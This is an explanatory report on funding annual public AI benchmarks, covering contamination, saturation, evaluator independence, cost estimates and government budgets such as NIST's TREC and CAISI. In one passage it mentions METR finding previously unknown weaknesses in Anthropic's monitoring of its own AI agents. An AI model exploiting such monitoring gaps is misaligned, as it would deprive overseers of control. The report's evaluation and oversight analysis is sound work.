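# Who pays for annual public AI benchmarks: funding models, independence and growth

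## What an annual public AI benchmark is and who pays for AI testing now

An annual public AI benchmark tests the leading AI systems on an updated set of tasks each year and publishes the scores. Ministries, companies that buy AI tools, journalists and researchers use such scores to compare systems they could not test themselves. Readers pay nothing, so someone else has to pay the people who write the tasks and cover the computing bill for running them. At present, the companies that build AI systems run most of the tests they report when they release a new one.

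In the narrow sense, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems. Each task, called an item, may be a multiple-choice question, a programming problem, or an open question graded against a marking scheme by a person or, increasingly, another AI model. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, in *Capability evaluations are not on track*, reserves "evaluation" for the complete process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions and the grading. The distinction matters because two evaluators can run the same benchmark with different instructions to the model and report different scores. The developer is the company or group that builds the system, the evaluator is the organisation that designs or runs the tests, and a funder is whoever supplies money, computing time or free access to models.

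AI benchmark testing is still a young field. In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST invited comments on a draft guide to it, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### Why the items have to change

AI models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model may memorise them, and its score then overstates how well it can answer new questions. To prevent this problem, called contamination, evaluators usually keep some questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. These are known as held-out items. The industry consortium MLCommons built its AILuminate benchmark with reserve sets of prompts that it can rotate in, as MINT Lab reports in *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). NIST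 has launched a programme called AITE that tests models on data they have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's online interface has to send its secret questions to the developer's own computers, which could expose them. MINT Lab describes a trial on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that tried to keep the questions hidden from Google. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that, in this setup, Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The partners published the method but no score.

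Saturation is a separate problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score too close together for anyone to tell them apart, and when those scores also lie near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. To measure it, they take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which comes close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise and sinks towards 0 when it is large. On a test of 10,000 items, for instance, a leader at 90% and a fifth-placed model at 88% give an index of about 0.8, which falls in the band they label high. With the fifth model at 75%, the index is below 0.001. (By default they treat a test as if it had only the square root of its real number of items, 100 in this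 example, because a few gigantic benchmarks would otherwise look unsaturated almost automatically.)

By this measure, Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language benchmarks, more often in the older ones. Keeping test items private made little difference, although only four of the 60 were private, too few for a firm conclusion. The result is still plausible, because a model that can't memorise the answers can still get better at the subject. Benchmarks that experts curated held out longer, but differences in age make it hard to compare ways of making items. A yearly programme therefore needs harder items as well as unseen ones.

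Keeping a benchmark private also doesn't guarantee that its scores match what users experience. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of developers, evaluators, funders and users. In the simulation, private benchmarks narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few. The paper offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

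### One round, step by step

A round is one yearly cycle of the programme, from writing new items to publishing results. It starts with the choice of subjects. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to state why they are testing before they decide how, and then to define precisely what they will measure and what they will leave out. For example, "science" is too loose, but "the ability to answer graduate-level science questions" is precise enough. The guidance is for evaluators who choose existing tests, but a programme that writes its own has to make the same decisions and more.

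Subject experts then draft the items, and other experts check them for wrong answers and ambiguous wording. The evaluator also has to decide how many items to include, since a small set cannot distinguish between two systems of similar strength. Translating items can make scores harder to interpret. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, adapted many of its tasks from English. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that a low score may then reflect the adaptation rather than the model.

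Evaluators also need access to the system they are testing. They can usually buy access to one already on the market like any other customer, but they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased one. Developers sometimes give free usage credits, which are an in-kind contribution, meaning support in staff, computing time or model access instead of money. None of the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied documented access to a model before its release, so the projects' findings arrived after the developer had decided to launch.

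The evaluator then runs the tests. The International Network wants the scoring criteria and graders to stay the same for every model, but is more flexible about prompts. Identical prompts suit some purposes, while an evaluator that wants to measure the most a model can do may have to adapt them to each one. Running each item several times makes the score more stable but costs more.

The next step is verification. When software does the grading, the International Network advises evaluators to check a representative sample of its grades against human judgement. In the network's joint test of AI agents in July 2025, automated grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues. A country that relied only on the automated scores in those languages could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

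After publication, the evaluator retires items that have leaked or become too easy, and the next round begins. If all the items change, a score of 70% last year cannot be compared with 60% this year, so the evaluator has to carry over some secret items or run older systems on the new set.

### Paying, commissioning, testing and being tested

Any test involves a funder, a client who decides that the test should happen and for what purpose, a tester, and a developer whose system is tested. These roles were fairly separate in a recent case. Founders Pledge, a charity that channels entrepreneurs' donations, gave $200,000 to the nonprofit Apart Research, which was conducting tests of AI manipulation on developers' models. The client was the EU AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models under European law.

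A developer that tests its own model before release fills all four roles. An outside evaluator takes over only the testing, and often only part of it. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that external evaluations typically take place when leading developers agree to them or commission and pay for them. They argue that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

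The organisation that writes an AI test need not be the one that runs it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* describes four ways of developing tests: by a government, by a government with contractors, by outside organisations funded by grants, and by AI companies themselves. It also notes that developing a test is not always clearly separate from conducting it. For a yearly benchmark, the writing process should be protected at least as well as the running of the test, because anyone who knows the held-out items in advance can train a model for them.

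### Three powers that make an evaluator independent

Independence here means that an evaluator can choose its tests, publish unwelcome results and survive the loss of any one funder. Adan and colleagues use a similar standard but add the practical ability to run the tests. They applied it to twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa between 2022 and 2025, asking who decided what to test and who controlled the computing power, data, funding and model access.

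No project that controlled only its design rated above partial independence. The only two that rated high controlled both their design and their own resources. They were the Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition and SAfriSenti, a project at two South African universities. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between control and independence is partly built into their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. With only twelve cases, the link is no more than a pattern.

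Their coding also treats a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it during the funded period, while free credits from a technology company count as partial control. This seems right for a single project, but it is generous for a programme that must run every year, because the grant ends. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the computing time Sunbird used for its tests. SAfriSenti had no outside funder but relied on volunteers to label its data. None of the five African benchmarking projects documented computing access beyond the current project, so the third power was the scarcest even among the most independent projects.

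The institute that writes a test's tasks does not always control the scoring or run the models. In the July 2025 joint test, Kenya's AI Safety Institute brought in local risks by writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institutes' framework governed the scoring and the lead ran the models. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's, and Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already arisen. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) dates the first assessment of a leading developer's internal systems to March 2026, when the nonprofit METR found previously unknown weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. Embedded assessments can examine internal practices that a public benchmark cannot, but they do not rank one company's product against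 another's.

### Why readers do not pay

Published benchmark scores are what economists call a public good. A ministry's use of the scores doesn't stop a bank or a school from using them, and once they are on the open web, nobody can charge people to read them. Dave and colleagues describe AI evaluation as "shared measurement infrastructure" that developers use to assess themselves, customers to choose products, funders to allocate money and regulators to guide their actions.

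Wide use does not bring in revenue. Suppose a round costs $2 million and fifty organisations would each make decisions worth $100,000 more because of it. Their combined gain would be $5 million, so the round is well worth running. But no single organisation gains enough to pay for it alone, and each does best if the other forty-nine pay. A paywall would bring in some money, but it would shut out the readers who gain least, and the programme would no longer be public.

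The funder does not have to be a government. A developer may gain enough from a respected score to cover the whole cost, and a donor may value informing the public for its own sake. Whoever pays will have some reason beyond reading the results, and that reason may not be neutral. The evaluator can also sell private services, such as confidential testing for a company, but it may then have to judge its own customer.

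### Where the money comes from today

The most direct evidence on current funding comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests behind its release. The study traced every evaluation in those cards to the organisation that carried it out and then to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations it mapped, developers carried out 68% internally and other organisations carried out the remaining 166 or so.

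There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' model cards. Some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders repeatedly supported these evaluators, and the concentration was significantly greater than chance allocation would produce. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that runs its own benchmarks, shows how much can depend on one donor. Its *Funders* page lists a single general grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

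The study relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could be wrong in either direction. Outside evaluators may have undisclosed contracts that make them more dependent on developers than they appear, or unlisted small donors that make their funding base broader than it appears. The study also relies on system cards, which developers write, so it leaves out public leaderboards that test a model after its release unless a developer cites them. The 68% figure is a fair description of the evidence developers present at launch, but it is a weaker guide to AI testing as a whole and doesn't measure the share of money spent, because it counts evaluations.

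Developers and outside evaluators also choose to test different things. A 2026 conference paper listed by the Munich Center for Machine Learning found that developers' own reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. They could not fully replace the developers, because only developers can report with authority on matters such as the origin of their training data.

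Benchmark-making is also concentrated in a few countries. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025) traces 83% of the benchmark outputs in one public registry to three countries, even as model-building spread to more of them. A programme funded by several countries would depart from this pattern. It could draw on five kinds of funding, though the fifth, a common fund, has only been proposed in AI testing.

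| Who would pay | How the money or help arrives | Example from AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | Budget of a public agency | NIST's AITE programme, which PYMNTS describes |
| Groups of countries | Shared costs, or staff and computing in kind | Singapore's platform ran all ten languages in a 2025 joint test, according to Adan and colleagues |
| Foundations and individual donors | Grants and gifts | Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI |
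| AI companies and investors, by choice | Fees, sponsorship, free model access | OpenAI's free credits for Uhura, an African-language benchmark that Adan and colleagues studied |
| Companies, by law | Compulsory fees into a common account | The fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose |

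## What one yearly round costs

The work of a round adds up to a bill with five parts:

> Cost of a round = staff and security + (new items × cost per item) + (models × tasks × repeats × languages × cost per run) + human baselines + (added languages × cost of translation and local checking per language)

The staff and security budget pays for the people who design the round, maintain the software and keep the held-out items secret. A programme needs them whether it tests five models or fifty. New items replace those that the evaluator retired after the last round. A run is one attempt by one model at one task in one language, and evaluators repeat runs because the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks, so the evaluator has to pay people to take the test. For local checking, speakers of each language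 review the translated items and a sample of the grades.

The run term is the product of five numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the term. The evaluator chooses four of them. The fifth, the price of a run, depends on what developers charge and how much text their models produce. In recent tests, that price has ranged from a few cents to several hundred dollars.

### What the runs cost

The expensive tests are of AI agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each. This covered one attempt for each combination of model and agent software, so five attempts would have cost about $200,000.

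Their bill also leaves out labour. Before the team wrote shared software for the purpose, setting up one benchmark could take someone a week, and running it one task at a time could take several more. Some of the spending was wasted because the team paid for runs on a customer-service benchmark, then found that test data had leaked into the agent software and had to discard the results.

Costs vary widely around the $1.84 average. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) broke down the same leaderboard's costs and found that, on a set of 50 software repairs, the price per task ranged from $0.08 for DeepSeek R1 to $32 for Claude Opus 4.1 with high reasoning effort, a 400-fold difference. Newer tests can cost even more. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, another software benchmark, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier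 models.

The nonprofit ARC Prize publishes unusually detailed costs. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and ARC Prize tests commercial models on a held-out set of 55. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists twelve runs on that set, using six levels of reasoning effort and two kinds of supporting software. The cheapest run cost $17,332 and the most expensive $49,791, or between $315 and $905 per game. Testing this one model on this one benchmark cost about $358,500 in total. A human tester cost $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

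An evaluator could not easily have predicted those bills. With ARC Prize's standard software, the run with reasoning switched off cost the most and the run at maximum effort cost the least. A likely explanation is that a model that plans less makes more moves, and each move costs money.

Epoch AI handled the uncertainty by capping the cost in advance. Its FrontierMath Erdős benchmark has 68 unsolved problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, which ends after $300 of spending or 72 hours of work, so testing a model costs at most $20,400. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%) within those limits. Epoch then reran the model with larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the total to five. Computing for all the attempts cost more than $220,000, most of it spent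 on attempts that failed. Because the 3% score was achieved under a particular spending limit, a programme that publishes such scores without the limit leaves out part of the result.

### Why the bill rises while prices fall

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimated how these costs change over time by multiplying the amount of text that models processed on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming by the lowest price available at each date between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, but the price of running the record-holding model rose three- to eighteenfold a year.

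A record-setting run can cost more than the last one even as computing gets cheaper. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but the next percentage point takes a hundred times as much of it, the new run costs ten times as much.

The estimated rise is based on only seven record-holding models on the science benchmark and five on each of the others. Its upper end, eighteenfold a year, can't be a lasting trend, since a $20,000 run would cost about $6.5 million two years later. The direction is better supported than the rate, because Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen across all the models in the dataset, including cheap ones.

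ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the cheaper setting of OpenAI's o3 cost $2,680 for 100 tasks, or about $27 each. A year later, a leading result on a harder version of the test cost $30 a task. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's best score with the standard software cost about $475 a game. These are three different tests, so the figures don't measure a growth rate, but they show what an evaluator had to pay to keep testing the best systems on tasks that still challenged them.

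Falling model prices bring a yearly programme limited savings, because they come largely from new, cheaper models that match old scores. Developers rarely cut the price of an existing closed model, so rerunning last year's leading model to link one round to the next costs about as much as it did before.

### Why items wear out

Esposito and Zhang (2026) use an economic model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* to explain why writing new items is a permanent expense. In their model, a published score equals a system's true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random error divided by the benchmark's validity, B. The random part therefore has variance σ²/B², where σ² is the variance of the underlying error. If validity halves, that variance quadruples, and a gap between two systems becomes much harder to tell from chance.

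Validity is a sum over the items. Each item contributes

> weight × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current systems, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked or developers have tuned their systems to it. The function φ peaks when θ equals c, so an item separates systems best when it is about as hard as the best of them can manage. If every leading system passes an item, or every one fails it, the item contributes almost nothing. As systems improve, c rises past the fixed items and validity drains away even if nobody leaks a question.

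Recent benchmarks have fallen on both sides of that peak. Four of the first five models that Epoch tested on the Erdős problems scored zero, so the test could not rank those four. Every leading system scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with software suited to its design, though only 62.7% at best with the standard software. A programme that tested once a year could have missed most of the period in which the games were informative. Solutions can also become public quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, two months after the benchmark appeared. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch plans to drop solved problems when it compares models trained after the solutions came out, which keeps the comparison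 fair but leaves fewer items.

In their model, Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing an item rises with its difficulty, and at an increasing rate, because fewer and fewer experts can write harder items. Replacement items therefore become more expensive as AI systems improve. The model also includes a private producer that captures only a share, α, of the value that a valid benchmark creates for society. The producer keeps investing until its own return no longer covers the cost. If α is 0.2, it stops when one more dollar would still bring society five dollars of benefit.

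Both conclusions depend on assumptions, since the paper does not measure the cost curve and lists the size of α as an open question. It is easy to accept that α is below 1 for a public benchmark, because anyone can read the scores for free. It is more doubtful that the cost of items accelerates, and the evidence for this comes from one hiring platform, micro1, which places professionals in AI training and evaluation work.

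The micro1 data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. After allowing for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Harder evaluation work therefore pays better, at least in these data, but the figures are wage premiums for many kinds of task, not prices for finished benchmark items, and they do not show that the price of an item rises as AI systems improve.

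Two of the benchmarks already mentioned are counterexamples to the assumption of rising cost. Every leading system failed the ARC-AGI-3 games at launch, although members of the public could solve them. The Erdős problems are among the hardest benchmark items, yet they cost little to write because mathematicians had already posed them and an open library held formal statements for 50 of the 68. Software checks the proofs. An evaluator can get hard items cheaply by finding tasks that people do easily and machines don't, or subjects in which a computer can verify the answer. Neither approach works well for legal advice or medical diagnosis, where experts must write the question and agree on the answer, so the assumption is much more plausible for those subjects.

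### The price of an expert item and a human baseline

Each problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's main mathematics benchmark, took a professor or postdoctoral researcher several weeks of research, according to Digital Applied (2026). Assuming an expert costs $200,000 a year in salary and overheads, or about $4,000 a week, a three-week problem costs about $12,000. An item that the same expert can write in a day costs about $800, or $1,000 if a colleague spends a couple of hours checking it.

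Saving money on checking is easy but risky, because an error in the answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Digital Applied reports that when Epoch revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12. Specialists had written the problems, but 42% of them still had to be corrected or removed.

Evaluators also pay to test tasks they don't use. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the benchmark, reports that ARC Prize tried 414 candidate games on human testers and kept 135. The 486 testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. If each tester came once, the fees and bonuses totalled between $56,000 and $83,000, or about $400 to $600 for each game kept. The test centre and its staff cost extra.

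A human baseline for expert subjects requires people with rarer skills, but may need fewer of them. Participants in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition* spent four and a half hours on the problems for a guaranteed $150 each and a chance at a $10,000 prize pool. Prestige was probably part of the appeal, and a programme may not be able to count on it every year.

### A worked budget

Suppose a hypothetical programme tests 20 models on 500 tasks, running each task five times in each of ten languages. That makes 20 × 500 × 5 × 10 = 500,000 runs.

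*ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis* (Knoop, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 a task on ARC-AGI-2, while a system that the company Poetiq had built around another developer's model cost $30. At those prices per run, the 500,000 runs would cost between $1.1 million and $15 million.

The other terms need assumptions:

- **Staff and security.** Besides its game developers, the ARC-AGI-3 paper credits a lead designer, two engineers, a communications designer and a president. With a security specialist added, that makes six people, or $1.2 million at $200,000 each.
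- **New items.** The programme replaces half of its 500 tasks each year, at either $1,000 or $12,000 an item.
- **Human baselines.** Each new item costs $600, the upper end of the ARC-AGI-3 estimate.
- **Translation.** The programme translates each new item into nine further languages. Translating and checking it takes an hour per language, at $80, which is close to the hourly fee for ARC Prize's testers.

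| Part of the bill ($ million) | $2 runs, one-day items | $2 runs, three-week items | $30 runs, three-week items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and security | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| New items | 0.25 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Runs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 15.00 |
| Human baselines | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Translation and local checking | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| **Total** | **2.78** | **5.53** | **19.53** |

Staff is the largest cost in the cheapest version, at 43% of the total. The largest cost is expert items in the second version, at 54%, and runs in the third, at 77%. Human baselines and translation are small costs in all three, though translation would cost far more for long documents or for languages with few qualified reviewers. Adding a language is expensive mainly because every model has to run in it. At $30 a run, one more language adds $1.5 million in runs and $20,000 in translation.

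The $15 million figure is a high estimate for this design because it prices all 20 models at the rate of the most expensive. If four models cost $30 a run and the other sixteen cost $2, the runs cost $3.8 million in total, including $3 million for the four expensive models. A funder that wants to save money will therefore be tempted to leave out the most expensive models, which may well be the ones readers most want to see.

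Some tasks are too expensive to run at this scale. At Astra's $475 a game, 500,000 runs would cost about $237 million. A programme that includes long agent tasks has to use dozens of them instead of hundreds and repeat each only a few times.

### Where a programme can save

Repeats are the first place to look for savings, because running each task five times multiplies the run bill by five. How much precision they add depends on what the programme wants to compare. Suppose two equally good models each succeed nine times out of ten on half of the 500 tasks and once in ten on the other half. With one run per task, chance alone typically puts their scores 1.9 percentage points apart. Five repeats cut that to about 0.85. Ten languages with one run each already cut the gap in the overall score to about 0.6, if luck in one language is independent of luck in the next. Dropping the repeats would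 therefore cut the run bill from $15 million to $3 million and still give a usable overall ranking. The rankings within each language would be much less reliable, which matters if a member country joined to get a ranking in its own language.

A programme can also run fewer tasks. Ndzomga tested a rule on existing agent benchmarks: keep only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier systems solved. The rule fits Esposito and Zhang's point about difficulty near the frontier, and it removed 44% to 70% of the tasks. Even in the hardest check, which predicted results for unfamiliar agent software, the best selection method still put about 90% of pairs of systems in the right order. It was much worse at predicting the scores themselves, so a programme could use such a subset to identify the leading system but not to measure how far AI has advanced since last year. The rule also needs earlier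 results, which new items don't have. The programme would have to try them on a few models first, and each trial run sends secret items to another developer's computers.

*EarlyEval* describes a different saving, in which software predicts from the first steps of a run whether the agent will succeed and stops the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. In tests on three agent benchmarks, this saved a substantial amount of computing and largely preserved the rankings. The drawback for a public programme is that some of the published results would be forecasts, so a developer that did badly could fairly ask for the full runs.

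Spending caps are easier to defend if they are the same for everyone and the evaluator publishes them. ARC Prize stops a model once it has made five times as many moves as the median human needed for a level. The model loses few points this way, because the scoring rule squares efficiency and a level finished that slowly would earn only about 4%. Even with this cap, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score* reports that Opus 4.8 exceeded the organisation's $10,000 testing limit, after which ARC Prize decided to set a hard maximum for each game. When it later tested Astra, ARC Prize paid more than $17,000 for even the cheapest run.

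A dollar limit like Epoch's makes the budget predictable. At $300 per problem, testing 20 models on 68 problems costs at most $408,000, whatever developers charge. If prices rise, each model does less work for the same money, so scores could fall from one year to the next without any system having become worse. The evaluator therefore has to report prices alongside scores. A programme that fixes the amount of work instead can compare years more easily, but it needs a reserve for a year when the best model costs ten times more than the previous one.

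## Money from national governments

Even the $19.5 million version of the worked budget is a small sum for a national government. An agency requests the money, a legislature approves it for a limited period, and the agency then tests in-house, contracts the work out or gives grants. Any of these steps can run late or go wrong, which is a problem for a yearly programme.

Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, show how the budget steps overlap at the US standards agency. In June 2026 NIST was preparing its request for 2028 while Congress worked on the budget for 2027, and NIST's 2026 money required a review of its spending plan as well as a vote in Congress. Congress did not finish the 2026 budget until the end of January, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, although the fiscal year had begun in October. Stopgap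 laws usually keep agencies running at the previous year's level but rarely let them start anything new, so a new benchmark would have had eight months left for its whole first round.

Government funding also fluctuates, and the totals are a poor guide to what laboratories receive. For 2026 the White House requested $831.9 million for NIST, according to NIST (2025), and Congress approved $1,847.1 million. But $663 million of that went to projects picked by members of Congress, and funding for NIST's laboratory programmes fell slightly, from $857.2 million to $843.9 million. For 2027 the House proposed a total far above the White House's request, with a laboratory figure just below it.

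### In-house, by contract or by grant

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* compares four arrangements for developing evaluations, and governments can fund the first three.

| Who writes the test | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Good security, independence from AI companies, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little for outside evaluators |
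| The institute with contractors | Specialist knowledge, with fairly easy oversight | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Outside groups with grants | Room for experiments, and several teams can repeat each other's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| An AI company | Expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest and weak oversight |

The memo's method for choosing between them is to establish who is able to write the test, then decide who should. Ability depends on subject knowledge, technical skill, money, access to the model and, for some subjects, security clearance. Who should write it depends on how urgent the test is, whether the writer has a reason to want a flattering result, and whether a public body could tell if the test didn't work.

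The memo argues, for example, that a government institute should write a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced bioweapon, because the test may need classified information and deep access to the model. Testing how far a model helps someone misuse published biology requires expertise but no secret information, so the memo recommends that institutes fund several outside groups to write those tests and perhaps require AI companies to write some too.

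A yearly public comparison is more like the biology test that needs no secret information. Security clearance is an advantage of government testing, but it matters little for comparing models on coding, translation or tax law. Legal power matters more, because a legislature can require a developer to give outside testers access to an unreleased model, which no foundation can do. The memo also suggests that institutes negotiate access on the testers' behalf, so that testers depend less on contracts from the companies they assess.

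With grants, outside authors know the answers to the held-out items they write, a problem that the memo does not discuss. One solution is to pay several groups to write more items than the programme needs, then have the agency choose the final set in secret and run the models itself.

### What TREC cost and what it returned

Since 1992, NIST has run the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly public evaluation of software that searches large collections of documents. *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010) traces TREC to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which paid the NIST researcher Donna Harman to build a large test collection for one of DARPA's own programmes. Harman persuaded DARPA to release the collection and proposed a workshop where teams could compare their results. The first TREC used about 750,000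 documents, when the largest popular collection held about 12,000. The research arm of the US intelligence agencies has since joined NIST as a sponsor.

For TREC, NIST supplies the documents and queries, participants run their own software and submit the results, and judges then decide which documents are relevant. Public bodies spent $29 million on TREC between 1991 and 2009, or about $1.5 million a year in 2009 dollars. The cost was this low partly because NIST did not pay to run the systems. An AI benchmark can copy this arrangement only where developers can see the questions without spoiling the test. TREC can share its queries because the judging happens after teams submit, so there is no finished answer key to leak.

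TREC's participants also had less to lose than AI companies do now. NIST (2011) described TREC's research as "precompetitive", meaning that it comes before companies compete with products. An AI company whose model ranks fifth on a public benchmark may lose customers.

NIST commissioned the research institute RTI International to estimate what the money had achieved. Rowe and colleagues compared the actual record with a hypothetical one without TREC. They asked researchers how much TREC's resources were worth to them, a method called contingent valuation. Of the 404 people who answered, 93 worked in the United States, including 28 at companies that accounted for 58% of US corporate research spending in the field and 61 at universities and academic laboratories that accounted for 47% of academic spending.

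The US answers added up to $105 million in benefits, or $153 million when the team scaled them up to include organisations that had not replied. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefits came to $53.3 million or $80.7 million, against costs of $15.9 million. The study therefore reports a return of $3.35 to $5.07 for every public dollar.

The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. Respondents did not have to pay the amount they named, and most were TREC users: 83% had attended a workshop and 75% had published papers using its data. The comparison also assumes that nobody else would have built large test collections in eighteen years, which became less plausible as web search grew into an industry. NIST was also paying for a study of its own programme. A later paper by Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) is not an independent check, because all three worked on the original study.

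Even if respondents had named three times the true value, the lower estimate would still be about $1.12 per dollar, so only a large error would change the verdict. The ratio also leaves out the benefit to people who use search engines. Rowe and colleagues estimate that without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching between 1999 and 2009, but this estimate relies on researchers' guesses about how much of the improvement in search TREC had caused.

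It is less clear that an AI benchmark would earn a similar return. Among people who had used these resources, 85% called TREC's test collections very important for research, and 55% said the same of its workshops. Much of TREC's value seems to have come from material that anyone could reuse. A programme with held-out items can't release its current test, though it could publish each item after retiring it.

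TREC also fell behind in web search. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, credited it with reviving research on search, but told the RTI team that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s. Search companies were working with far larger collections than TREC offered. A public programme with a flat budget could fall behind in the same way when testing AI agents, because the expensive tasks are often the informative ones.

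### The American and British institutes

The US body closest to this role is a small unit of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For 2026, Congress provided "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. The cheapest version of the worked budget would cost $2.8 million, more than a quarter of that maximum, and the most expensive would cost nearly twice the maximum.

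Members of Congress and the White House have tried to raise the sum. In April 2026 members of the House asked the appropriations committees for full funding (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, 2026). The White House requested $28 million for 2027, up from what Gates and Szakal put at $11 million. In June a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By late November a bill that would provide $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 was still waiting for a vote, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). Even if Congress authorises the money, the centre can't spend it until Congress separately appropriates it.

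HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the centre stopped publishing its regular safety assessments, and that Congress began asking why in August 2026. The administration dismissed one director within days of hiring them in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to two presidential aides.

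None of this proves that anyone suppressed a result. A vacant post can also delay publication. 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an account of an Associated Press story, notes that some observers think working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Whatever the reason, the centre published nothing for readers waiting for this year's scores, even though Congress had funded it.

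The UK's AI Security Institute has more money and a longer funding plan. The science ministry, DSIT, set its budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and plans £60 million a year for the following four years. At 2% inflation, the last £60 million would buy as much as about £56.5 million in the first of those four years, while the price of testing record-holding models has been rising at least threefold a year. The budget could still cover even the $19.5 million programme about four times over, so whether the institute runs such a programme depends on its mandate.

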